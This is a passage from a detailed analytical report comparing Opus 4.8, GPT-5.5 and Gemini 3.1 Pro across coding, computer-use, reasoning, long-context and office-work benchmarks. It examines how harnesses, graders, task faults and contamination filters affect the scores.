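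An outside audit, *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026), found that four of the benchmark's 113 reference solutions, including one for the monitoring program Prometheus, failed their own verifiers. Running each solution through its verifier is a basic check that requires no AI model. All 113 failed at first because Kim's set-up lacked a software component. After Kim installed it, the other 109 passed.

Kim couldn't tell whether the cause was a broken task, an unreliable test or software that had changed since release. Version 1.1 fixed problems with unreliable tests and changed software on some tasks. Four tasks are worth 3.5 points, and GPT-5.5's lead on version 1 was about 14 tasks. The faults could have produced that lead only if many more tasks were broken in ways that reference solutions don't reveal.

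DeepSWE's protection against contamination will also weaken over time. Datacurve publishes the tasks, tests and reference solutions, so developers could include them in future training data, on purpose or by accident. This is unlikely to have affected the three models, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before DeepSWE and Opus 4.8 came out two days after it.

Datacurve sells coding data for training models, and AI Engineer reports that it helps AI laboratories track their models on DeepSWE. A benchmark that exposes weaknesses in leading models is good advertising for that data, and *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* quotes an online comment making this complaint. Datacurve therefore has a reason to make models in general look weak, but no obvious reason to favor OpenAI's. It has published the full record of its runs, so others can check its results.

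Artificial Analysis quickly adopted DeepSWE, adding it to its Coding Agent Index in June 2026 in place of SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, its own variant of SWE-bench Pro. It used version 1 until September, then moved to version 1.1. In October it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition that grades whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code change. The methodology page doesn't give reasons for either replacement. The index measures different things before and after each change, so a difference between a model's scores may have nothing to do with its ability.

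### FrontierSWE: a narrow win for Opus 4.8

FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, has much larger tasks. The first version has 17, and an agent gets 20 hours for each. In one, the agent must build a database server that behaves like PostgreSQL but stores its data in SQLite, a much simpler system. In others, it must improve a compiler (which turns source code into runnable programs) so that the programs it produces run faster, or design a better method for training AI models. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents work for 11 hours per task on average and almost never solve one completely.

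FrontierSWE measures how far the agent got, for example how much faster a program became or how many features work, because pass-or-fail marking would give nearly every model zero. Each model makes five attempts. The leaderboard ranks the models on each task, once by their average attempt and once by their best. It then averages each set of ranks over all the tasks.

Opus 4.8 came first on both measures, with an average rank of 2.74 for its typical attempts and 2.26 for its best ones. Opus 4.7 came third on both, at 4.15 and 3.68. Every model ran at extra-high effort, so Opus 4.8 did not use its max setting. According to Anthropic, Proximal had found that earlier Opus models attempted more ambitious solutions than other agents, which produced the best peak results but made them less consistent. Opus 4.8 also leads on typical attempts, so it seems to have become more consistent while keeping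 its strong peak results.

CodeSOTA's *FrontierSWE* gives "dominance" scores of 83% for Opus 4.8, 79% for GPT-5.5 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, among 11 models. These scores match the models' average ranks if dominance is the share of the other ten models that a model beats on a typical task, which is (11 − r)/10 for an average rank r. Opus 4.8's average rank of 2.74 gives 82.6%, and the formula also reproduces CodeSOTA's scores for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

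The implied average ranks are about 3.1 for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by less than half a place per task, or about six places over 17 tasks, so a few different results could have reversed their order. Ranks also don't measure the size of a win, since making a program slightly faster than a rival's earns the same place as making it twice as fast. Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost four places per task, so a few different results would be much less likely to reverse it.

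Proximal has since made a second version. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, including rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language and decoding speech from recordings of brain activity. Models now receive scores from 0 to 100% instead of ranks, and all use the same harness. The new scores can't be compared with the ranks from the first version.

Opus 4.8 also came first on Mercor's APEX-SWE, with 45.3% at high effort. That score alone doesn't show the size of any lead over GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

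### Why the leader changes from test to test

| Test | Size of task | Instructions | Harness and effort | Grading | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | about 107 lines of code | detailed requirements and interface | each developer's own; Opus 4.8 at max | pass or fail, mostly with the project's own tests | Opus 4.8 by 10.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | varied command-line jobs with time limits | a description of each job | Terminus-2; Opus 4.8 at high | pass or fail | GPT-5.5 by 3.6 points |
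| DeepSWE 1.1 | about 668 lines of code | short request | mini-SWE-agent; Opus 4.8 at max | pass or fail, with new tests of behaviour | GPT-5.5 by 8 points |
| FrontierSWE, first version | up to 20 hours of work | open-ended goal | all models at extra-high | degree of success, then rank | Opus 4.8 by about 0.4 places |

Chance could easily explain the leads on Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE, but it is a poor explanation for the contrast between SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. Opus 4.8 leads by 10.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and trails by 8 on DeepSWE, a difference of 18.6 points, or about 2.7 standard errors by the simple formula. The two tests, or the ways people ran them, probably favour different models.

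The harness is an obvious possible explanation, because each developer used its own for SWE-bench Pro but not for the other benchmark. Datacurve compared mini-SWE-agent with the developers' tools and reported similar results, but it used only ten SWE-bench Pro tasks, with one run for each combination of model and harness. Kim rightly objects that such a small trial can't show that the harness makes no difference. Switching to mini-SWE-agent may also affect the models differently. According to *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters*, OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on different editing tools, and mini-SWE-agent offers neither.

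Terminal-Bench provides better evidence on this point. GPT-5.5 stayed ahead there when both models used their own developers' tools, so its lead doesn't depend on a shared harness. In Anthropic's run, Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead in mini-SWE-agent, the harness in which it loses on DeepSWE. It would be odd for the same harness to erase a large Opus 4.8 lead on DeepSWE and produce its best result on Terminal-Bench. The harness may still affect the size of the gaps, but it probably isn't the main reason for the reversal.

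Copying or memorisation could explain part of the reversal, because DeepSWE contains nothing that a model could have retrieved or memorised. Opus 4.8 kept a smaller lead on SWE-bench Multilingual in Jain's sealed tests, but those tests cover only retrieval. Nobody has published a comparable test of how much Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have memorised.

The one relevant experiment gives little support to the idea that DeepSWE's shorter instructions favor GPT-5.5. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interface from SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1 shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2. However, those models are much older, and their scores fell so low that there was little room for a gap.

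The instructions affect how models check their work. SWE-bench Pro's prompt says that the tests have already been handled, and Shi said this discouraged even GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 from writing their own. DeepSWE's prompt doesn't mention tests. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote new tests in more than 80% of DeepSWE runs but in only 3–28% of SWE-bench Pro runs. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote tests much less often than those two models. This may be one reason it does so badly there, because an agent that doesn't test its code is less likely to notice its mistakes. The difference in prompts doesn't obviously favour GPT-5.5 over Opus 4.8.

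Grading might explain the difference between the DeepSWE and FrontierSWE results. Shi said that Claude models tend to miss parts of a request, such as supporting only one of the two kinds of code in the earlier example. GPT models missed the fewest requirements. Shi said this happened in about two in three Claude runs, but that can't be true of the best models, since Opus 4.7 passed 54% of its runs. The figure may refer to failed runs or include weaker Claude models. If Opus 4.8 also misses requirements, its score would suffer heavily under DeepSWE's pass-or-fail grading, while on FrontierSWE it would still get credit for the parts that work.

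That would fit Opus 4.8's loss on one test and its win on the other, but not its lead on SWE-bench Pro, which is also scored pass or fail and has longer lists of requirements that a model could forget. The data to check this may already exist, because DeepSWE 1.1's verifier records the fraction of tests each run passed as well as the final verdict. If Opus 4.8's failed runs passed a much larger share of their tests than GPT-5.5's did, pass-or-fail scoring would explain at least some of the gap.

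## Computer and browser use: Online-Mind2Web and OSWorld-Verified

A lot of everyday computer work requires an agent to look at a screen, click and type as a person would. In Anthropic's two headline results for this kind of work, Opus 4.8 scored 84% on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, and 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a desktop computer. Anthropic ran the desktop test itself and describes the set-up. The website score comes from a customer, with almost no detail about how the customer obtained it.

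### Where the 84% comes from

The figure appears in a customer testimonial on Anthropic's product page for Opus 4.8. The customer ranks the model above every other browser agent it has tested and calls the result a "meaningful jump" over Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Vellum attributes the statement to Miguel Gonzalez of Browserbase, a company that runs cloud web browsers for AI agents to control. The results table in Anthropic's system card does not include Online-Mind2Web.

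Browserbase also makes Stagehand, an open-source framework for browser agents, and publishes a model comparison under that name. Stagehand (2026) lists Opus 4.8 at 83.3%, GPT-5.5 at 76.2% and Opus 4.7 at 69.0%. The testimonial may be based on these scores, but the table omits the benchmark, the grader, the number of tasks and any score for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The scores don't fit a full run of Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks. GPT-5.5's exact score is 76.19%, which is not a whole number of tasks out of 300, and averaging three or five full runs doesn't produce it either. The scores of all three models do fit a set of 42 tasks, of which Opus 4.8 would have solved 35, GPT-5.5 32 and Opus 4.7 29. On a set that small, Opus 4.8's lead is less than one standard error over GPT-5.5 and about 1.6 standard errors over Opus 4.7.

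The scores of older models are another reason for doubt. Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* lists Browserbase's earlier Online-Mind2Web results as 65% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the newer table, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use has 42.9% and Sonnet 4.5 has 59.5%. Browserbase must have changed the tasks, the harness or the grading, and it may have switched to a different benchmark.

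Neither Anthropic nor Browserbase appears to have published Online-Mind2Web scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, or the harness, effort level, step limit and grader used for the 84% result. Others could try to repeat the test with Stagehand's public evaluation tool, which can run the benchmark, but they would have to guess the settings.

Browserbase has documented earlier evaluations much better. *Training & evaluating browser agents* describes a comparison it ran with Google DeepMind, in which it gave every model the same limits and published 3,772 human-checked evaluations, including the failures. Its work with Google also makes a general bias towards Claude unlikely. But Browserbase's testimonial is not a neutral source, because Anthropic chose which testimonials to print and has promoted Opus 4.8 in a webinar with Browserbase.

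### The test and its graders

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web in *An Illusion of Progress?* because they thought an older test, WebVoyager, made web agents look too good. Some agents had scored close to 90% on WebVoyager. They wrote a simple program that ran a Google search and opened one of the results, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

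The 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web cover 136 live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest package of hotel, flight and car from New York to San Francisco for two adults and a six-year-old, with free breakfast and a spa. It has to find and apply all the right filters, then compare the remaining options. Xue and colleagues class a task as easy if a person needs at most five steps and hard if a person needs eleven or more.

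In the original study, at least two people judged every run from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. This is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built an AI grader called WebJudge. It lists the task's requirements, rates each screenshot for relevance, and then uses the relevant screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. When run on OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human verdict on 85.7% of runs.

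A grader that agrees with humans 85.7% of the time can still distort a comparison, because its errors don't fall evenly on all agents. Human graders gave OpenAI's Operator 61.3% and an agent based on Claude 3.7 56.3%, a lead of 5.0 points for Operator. WebJudge with o4-mini gave them 58.3% and 47.3%, a lead of 11.0 points. With GPT-4o, WebJudge put the lead at 12.1 points. All of these scores are for the same runs, so the choice of grader alone more than doubled the gap.

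Human graders and WebJudge can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* (2026) collects results from Yutori, a company with its own web agent. Human graders scored the model that Steel labels Claude 4.0 at 61.0% and Claude 4.5 at 55.0%, while WebJudge scored them at 47.7% and 59.3%.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) reports much lower agreement on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by a small model, Fara-7B. WebJudge matched the human verdict only 64% of the time and passed 40% of the runs that people had failed. The reported error rates together imply that people passed about one run in six, while WebJudge passed nearly half. A score of 84% isn't necessarily inflated to the same degree, because a stronger agent has fewer failed runs for WebJudge to pass by mistake.

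Rosset and colleagues built a stricter grader, the Universal Verifier, which lowered GPT-5's score on Online-Mind2Web from 62.0% to 48.6%. Part of that drop is probably due to the grader being too strict, because on the 106 runs it also rejected 31% of those that people had accepted.

Miguel Gonzalez-Fernandez of Browserbase, probably the person Anthropic quotes, co-wrote the paper. According to Browserbase's *Building verifiers for computer use agents*, the company's evaluation tool can grade runs with a version of this verifier. If the verifier rejected 31% of good runs, even a perfect agent would score only about 69%. The 84% therefore probably came from a more lenient grader, unless the verifier makes fewer mistakes with stronger agents.

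### Why testers get different scores on live websites

Web tasks can become outdated as websites change and dates pass. Browserbase cites a WebVoyager task that asks for a hotel in Chennai for a night in December 2023. Xue and colleagues based many Online-Mind2Web tasks on Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset. They checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were either impossible or had outdated reference steps. They promised to replace tasks that stop working with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but models tested at different times may face different tasks.

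Some sites also block automated visitors, so a score depends partly on how well the browser avoids detection. Browserbase sells browsers designed for this, and an agent might do worse with an ordinary one.

Müller, whose company Browser Use sells a competing browser agent, says many companies exclude tasks they consider impossible from their scores. An agent that solves 240 of the 300 tasks scores 80%, but if its testers exclude 15 of the tasks it failed, its score rises to 84.2%.

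Published scores on this benchmark vary so widely that a single percentage means little. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% for GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, working from screenshots alone. That is well above Opus 4.8's 84%, but Müller points out that OpenAI published neither its grader nor its harness. Stagehand's table lists GPT-5.4 at 42.9%. Müller's own company reports 97% with an agent that can also write Python code to read web pages, graded by an AI judge that the company built. Steel lists a system based on the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5%, while Müller lists it at 86%.

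None of this shows that Opus 4.8 is worse at using websites than GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6. Gonzalez's sentence is the only public evidence comparing Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the same set-up on this benchmark. It is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is better, and it doesn't cover Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### OSWorld-Verified: short tasks on a desktop computer

OSWorld-Verified gives the agent an Ubuntu virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset before each attempt, so changes to websites don't affect most of its tasks. The agent sees the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard to edit documents, manage files or browse the web. A script written for the task then checks the result.

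OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026) explains that testers can leave out the Google Drive tasks, which need manual configuration. Anthropic ran the remaining 361, allowing at most 100 steps per task and averaging the usual five runs at max effort. OpenAI gives human performance as 72.4%, and Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score higher.

Most of the tasks are short. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper on a harder successor, reports a median human completion time of roughly two minutes for them. A few tasks may also be impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failed runs from several benchmarks and attributed seven of them, or 4.7%, to broken tasks, including one OSWorld task that no agent could have completed. An impossible task lowers every model's score by about 0.3 points and does not change the gaps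 between models.

### How Opus 4.7 gained 4.8 points without changing

Opus 4.7's rise from 78.0% to 82.8% followed two changes to Anthropic's harness.

One change fixed a fault in the zoom tool, which lets a model enlarge part of the screen to see small details. The fault appeared when the model combined the tool with batched actions (several actions sent together). The other change raised the model's output limit per turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. Models at max effort reason at length, so under the lower limit a model could have run out of tokens before it chose an action. Anthropic doesn't give the separate effect of each change. It concluded that it had been underreporting its earlier models' OSWorld results too.

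Opus 4.8 scores only 0.6 points higher than Opus 4.7 in the new set-up, a difference of about two tasks. With the same lead in the old set-up, it would have scored about 78.6%.

| Anthropic's set-up | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 (78.7) | Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 78.0 | about 78.6 (estimate) | about −0.1 | about 2.4 |
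| After the changes | 82.8 | 83.4 | 4.7 | 7.2 |

On this estimate, Opus 4.8's entire lead over GPT-5.5 comes from the harness changes. The estimate could be off by a few points, since Opus 4.8 may use the zoom tool or long reasoning more or less than Opus 4.7 does. But the improvement from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is too small to account for much of the 4.7-point lead. The rescoring also moved Opus 4.7 from slightly behind GPT-5.5 to 4.1 points ahead.

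Anthropic was right to make the correction, because testing a model with a broken tool understates the performance users will get with a working one. The old tie was therefore misleading.

Only Anthropic's side of the comparison changed. GPT-5.5's 78.7% still comes from OpenAI's own run in April. If OpenAI's harness had no such fault, 4.7 points is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the two models at their best. But it may have had faults that OpenAI didn't notice, just as Anthropic missed its own for several models. If such a fault lowered GPT-5.5's score as much as Anthropic's lowered Opus 4.7's, correcting it would erase the lead. The lead is also less than two standard errors by the simple formula, so OSWorld-Verified doesn't establish that Opus 4.8 uses a desktop better than GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is more secure, but Google's figure hasn't been rechecked in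 this way either.

### Longer desktop tasks

OSWorld 2.0 compares the models without relying on each developer's own run. Its 108 tasks come from seven professional fields and take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each, about 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. Several agents were run on each task before release to find gaps in the scoring.

The models do far worse on these tasks. According to the abstract of *OSWorld2.0*, Opus 4.8 came first, fully completing 20.6% of tasks at its maximum reasoning setting, with batched actions and up to 500 steps. It scored 54.8% with partial credit. GPT-5.5's full-completion rate levelled off near 13%, but it used far fewer tokens. Opus 4.8 completed about eight more tasks than GPT-5.5, a difference of 1.5 standard errors by the simple formula, so chance could still explain it.

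Step limits and tools affect these results too. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports results with a limit of 150 steps, where GPT-5.5 earned 46.7% for partial progress and Opus 4.7 only 20.3%. But GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one step, while Opus 4.7 used the standard tool, so GPT-5.5 could do more before it reached the limit. Opus 4.8's win came with batched actions and more than three times as many steps. The win is a good sign of what the model can do when allowed many steps, but it doesn't reliably indicate which model would finish more work under a tight limit.

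## Reasoning, web search and long documents

Opus 4.8 leads on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on GraphWalks, an artificial test of reasoning over long inputs. It is level with GPT-5.5 on web search and research mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on factual knowledge and languages other than English.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors collected them from nearly 1,000 experts, as they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and about 14% of the questions include an image. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

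Contributors first tried their questions on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and could submit only those that nearly all of the models got wrong. About 13,000 questions passed this check, and expert reviewers narrowed them down to the final set. The organisers also removed questions whose answers a model could easily find with a search tool. Some errors remain, and the estimated rate of expert disagreement in the last audit was 15.4%. That would matter much more for a model scoring 85% than for models scoring around 50%.

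Anthropic ran the exam both without tools, when the model had only its training and reasoning, and with tools that let it search the web, open pages and run code.

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 49.8 | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| With tools | 57.9 | 52.2 | 51.4 |
| Gain from tools | 8.1 | 10.8 | 7.0 |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 the most, which narrows Opus 4.8's lead over it. The lead over Gemini grows slightly.

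The exam's questions and answers are public, so a model with a search tool could look them up. Anthropic therefore blocked web addresses that matched a list of patterns. The list covers the exam's website, the paper about it, all of Hugging Face (where the organisers host the questions) and homework sites such as Course Hero. No list can cover every copy, so Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.6 to check the record of each run and flag any that seemed to have found an answer in a source about the exam. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong.

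Google also says it used a blocklist for Gemini's run with tools, but its model card doesn't name the blocked sites. A filter that lets more answers through would raise a model's score, so differences between the developers' filters could affect the comparison in either direction. Blocking pages also doesn't stop a model from recalling answers it memorised in training. The organisers keep a private set of questions to check for memorisation, but Anthropic gives no score on it for Opus 4.8.

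### A one-point lead in an outside test

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the models itself and found much closer scores. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports 46% for Opus 4.8 and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This 1-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 1.5 points, so the result is a tie.

Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* covers only the 2,158 questions without images, while Anthropic used all 2,500. On the leaderboard, each model answers each question once, and a language model compares the answer with the reference.

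The missing images can't explain much of the gap between the two tests. Opus 4.8 scored almost four points lower with Artificial Analysis than with Anthropic, while Gemini scored slightly higher there than in Google's own run. If Opus 4.8 solves 46% of the text questions, it would have to solve about 74% of the image questions to reach 49.8% overall, which is hard to believe.

A more likely cause is how much reasoning each tester allowed. Anthropic allowed up to a million tokens per question, and some of its runs without tools took longer than the one-hour limit on its public service. Artificial Analysis gives each model the maximum output that its developer allows, which is 128,000 tokens for Opus 4.8. The graders also differed. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6, which might slightly favor another Claude model, though short, exact answers limit this bias.

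Artificial Analysis' result is probably the better guide for customers, who have to work within the public limits. On that evidence, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are about equally good at these questions. Newer models score well above both, including Claude Fable 5, which scores 55.5% on the same leaderboard.

### BrowseComp: one agent or several

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are on the open web but hard to find. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 search, page-reading and code tools, and a limit of 10 million tokens per question. Whenever the agent's working text reached 200,000 tokens, the harness condensed it so that the agent could continue. Anthropic used a blocklist and also hid any page that contained the word "browsecomp".

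A single Opus 4.8 agent scored 84.3%, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sampling error could account for both gaps. Opus 4.7 scored 79.8% in the same set-up, below both rivals.

Anthropic's higher figure, 88.5%, comes from a team of agents. One copy of Opus 4.8 acts as an orchestrator and has no search tools. It starts other copies, gives them parts of the problem and waits for all of them to report. Each helper has its own 200,000-token context window, so the team can follow many leads without filling one agent's window. The orchestrator also had an unlimited token budget. The system card originally listed a limit of one million tokens, which Anthropic corrected on 3 June.

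The 88.5% is therefore better compared with the 90.1% of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with extra parallel computing. This comparison is still rough, because the two companies may have used very different amounts of computing per question.

In Anthropic's results, agent teams improved speed more than accuracy. Five copies of Opus 4.8 working as equals scored 85.4%, about a point more than the single agent, and by Anthropic's estimate took a fifth of the time, though they used more tokens. The median speed-up was about threefold on the hardest questions, but there was none on the easiest.

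### Where Gemini 3.1 Pro leads

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is too small to matter. Gemini scored 94.3%, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tied at 93.6%, a difference of between one and two questions. Experts with PhDs get about 65% of the questions right, and skilled non-experts get 34%, even with web access. Each model misses only 11 to 13 questions, so the test is no longer useful for distinguishing them.

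The multilingual results are more informative. Global MMLU (GMMLU) tests general knowledge in 42 languages. Anthropic groups the languages by how much training text is available, from "high-resource" languages such as French to "low-resource" ones such as Igbo.

| GMMLU | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| 15 high-resource languages | 91.6 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
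| 14 mid-resource languages | 91.4 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| 12 low-resource languages | 87.4 | 90.3 | 88.3 |
| All languages | 90.4 | 92.2 | 90.6 |

Gemini leads in every group, and its lead is about twice as large in the low-resource languages as in the others. It is 6.4 points ahead in Igbo. Opus 4.8 beats Gemini in only one of the 12 low-resource languages, Kyrgyz.

Gemini's lead is larger on INCLUDE, at 90.7% to 87.6%. INCLUDE's questions come from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages, so it tests local knowledge as well as language. Anthropic ran all the models on these tests itself and had no reason to favour Google, which makes the results more convincing. Anthropic tested the older GPT-5.4, so the results don't include GPT-5.5. Both tests are multiple choice, and Anthropic cautions that they may not capture how fluently a model writes.

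AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, awards a point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer, and gives no points for declining to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.9, Opus 4.8 came second with 27.4, and GPT-5.5 scored lower than both.

Opus 4.8 answered 46.6% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 35.9%. These figures are consistent with its score of 27.4 if the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. Out of 1,000 questions, it would then answer 466 correctly and 192 wrongly, and give no full answer to the other 342. Subtracting the 19.2% it got wrong from the 46.6% it got right gives the score.

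By the same arithmetic, Gemini would need about 51% correct answers to score 32.9 even if its hallucination rate were as low as Opus 4.8's, and it would need more if its rate were higher. Artificial Analysis reports that Anthropic's models have substantially lower hallucination rates than Google's. Gemini evidently won by answering more questions correctly, but it is also more likely to make up an answer when it doesn't have the right one. Someone who can't check a model's answers might reasonably prefer Opus 4.8 despite its lower score.

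### Mathematics and physics

ArxivMath tests research-level mathematics with problems from the summaries of newly published papers. MathArena, which evaluates models on mathematics, adds new problems every month. Anthropic used the 71 problems from March and April 2026 to avoid any that Opus 4.8 might have seen in training.

Opus 4.8 scored 71.8%, GPT-5.5 71.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.8%. Anthropic took the other two models' scores from MathArena's leaderboard. One problem is worth 1.4 points, so Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is about a quarter of a problem. Its 7.0-point lead over Gemini is less than one standard error because the test is so small.

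Opus 4.8 improved far more on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a written-proof contest for secondary-school students, scoring 96.7% compared with 69.3% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic lists no score for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result doesn't affect the ranking.

Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro on CritPt, a set of 71 research-level physics problems, but still scored below GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

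### GraphWalks: a large lead on very long inputs

GraphWalks fills the model's input with a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links. Each node's name is a meaningless string of letters and digits. In the Parents task, the model has to list every node that links directly to a given node. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, it starts at one node and follows the links outward for a set number of steps. The relevant links may be anywhere in the text, so the model can't succeed by reading only one part of it.

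| Task and input length in tokens | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS, 256,000 | 85.9 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 12.2 |
| BFS, one million | 68.1 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 22.7 |
| Parents, 256,000 | 99.3 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 9.2 |
| Parents, one million | 83.3 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 24.8 |

Anthropic made two corrections to the test, the first to the wording of the BFS task. Suppose A links to B and C, and both link to D. Only D is exactly two steps from A, but B, C and D are all within two steps. Under Anthropic's wording, the answer is clearly only D. A model that misread the task and listed all three would find the correct node, but only a third of its list would be right. Its F1 score would be 2 × (1/3 × 1)/(1/3 + 1), or 0.5.

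The second correction, full marks for a correct empty list, applies for example when no node links to the one in question.

If OpenAI used the published rule, which scores empty answers as zero, at most 9.9% of the shorter Parents problems can have an empty answer, because GPT-5.5 scored 90.1% on them. This correction could therefore explain Opus 4.8's entire 9.2-point lead there. But if empty answers are about as common in the million-token problems, it explains at most 10 points of the 24.8-point lead.

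The effect of the new BFS wording is harder to estimate. But Anthropic made the same corrections for Opus 4.7, which still scored below GPT-5.5 on both million-token tasks. The corrections therefore can't explain Opus 4.8's gains of more than 26 points over Opus 4.7, and most of Opus 4.8's lead on the longest inputs is probably real.

The longest problems exceed the one-million-token limit of Anthropic's public service, so only Anthropic can run them on Opus 4.8. The 256,000-token results are therefore more relevant to customers.

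Google's model card has no GraphWalks score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find specific passages in a long text, Gemini scored 84.9% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at one million. Scores on the two tests can't be compared directly, but Gemini has trouble with very long inputs too.

GraphWalks is also unlike reading real documents. On an Artificial Analysis test that uses documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 scored about the same as Opus 4.7. The improvement on GraphWalks may appear only with much longer inputs, or it may not carry over to contracts and reports.

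## Office work and combined rankings by outside evaluators

Outside organisations scored the models on all four tests of office work in Anthropic's table. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on each, though Gemini 3.5 Flash beat it on two. Opus 4.8 also narrowly took first place in a widely used combined ranking. The main exception is a simulation of running a small business for a year, in which Opus 4.8 earned much less than GPT-5.5.

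### GDPval-AA: comparing finished work

OpenAI's GDPval dataset has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. OpenAI developed them with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience, and published 220 of the tasks. Artificial Analysis uses those 220 for its own test, GDPval-AA.

The model must produce finished files, such as documents, slides or spreadsheets. One task, shown on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, is to make a stage plot, a diagram of where a band's musicians and equipment go. The model can leave out the extra instrument and drum microphones because the sound crew at each venue will handle them.

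Each model works in Stirrup, an open-source harness that provides a command line and a web browser. An AI judge then compares two models' files for the same task, without being told which model made which, and picks a winner or declares a tie. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test, the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini 3 Pro was still the judge in May, any bias toward Google's models did not keep Gemini 3.1 Pro from finishing far behind.

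These results determine the models' Elo ratings. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, A's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), with a tie counting as half a win.

Opus 4.8's 121-point lead over GPT-5.5 implies a win rate of about 67%. The other rows below apply the same formula to ratings from a copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* dated 3 June.

| Model | Elo rating | Confidence interval | Opus 4.8's implied win rate |
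|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 1,890 | 1,856–1,925 | – |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 1,769 | 1,737–1,800 | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, max | 1,753 | 1,712–1,793 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 1,656 | 1,630–1,686 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,314 | 1,288–1,341 | 96% |

The intervals for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 don't overlap. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the gap is between about 75 and 168 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 61% to 72% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is very probably better on this test, but GPT-5.5 produces the better file about a third of the time.

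Gemini 3.1 Pro would win only about eight of 220 comparisons with Opus 4.8. Its rating is one point below that of GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off (1,315). This is by far its worst result among the four office tests, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is rated 342 points higher.

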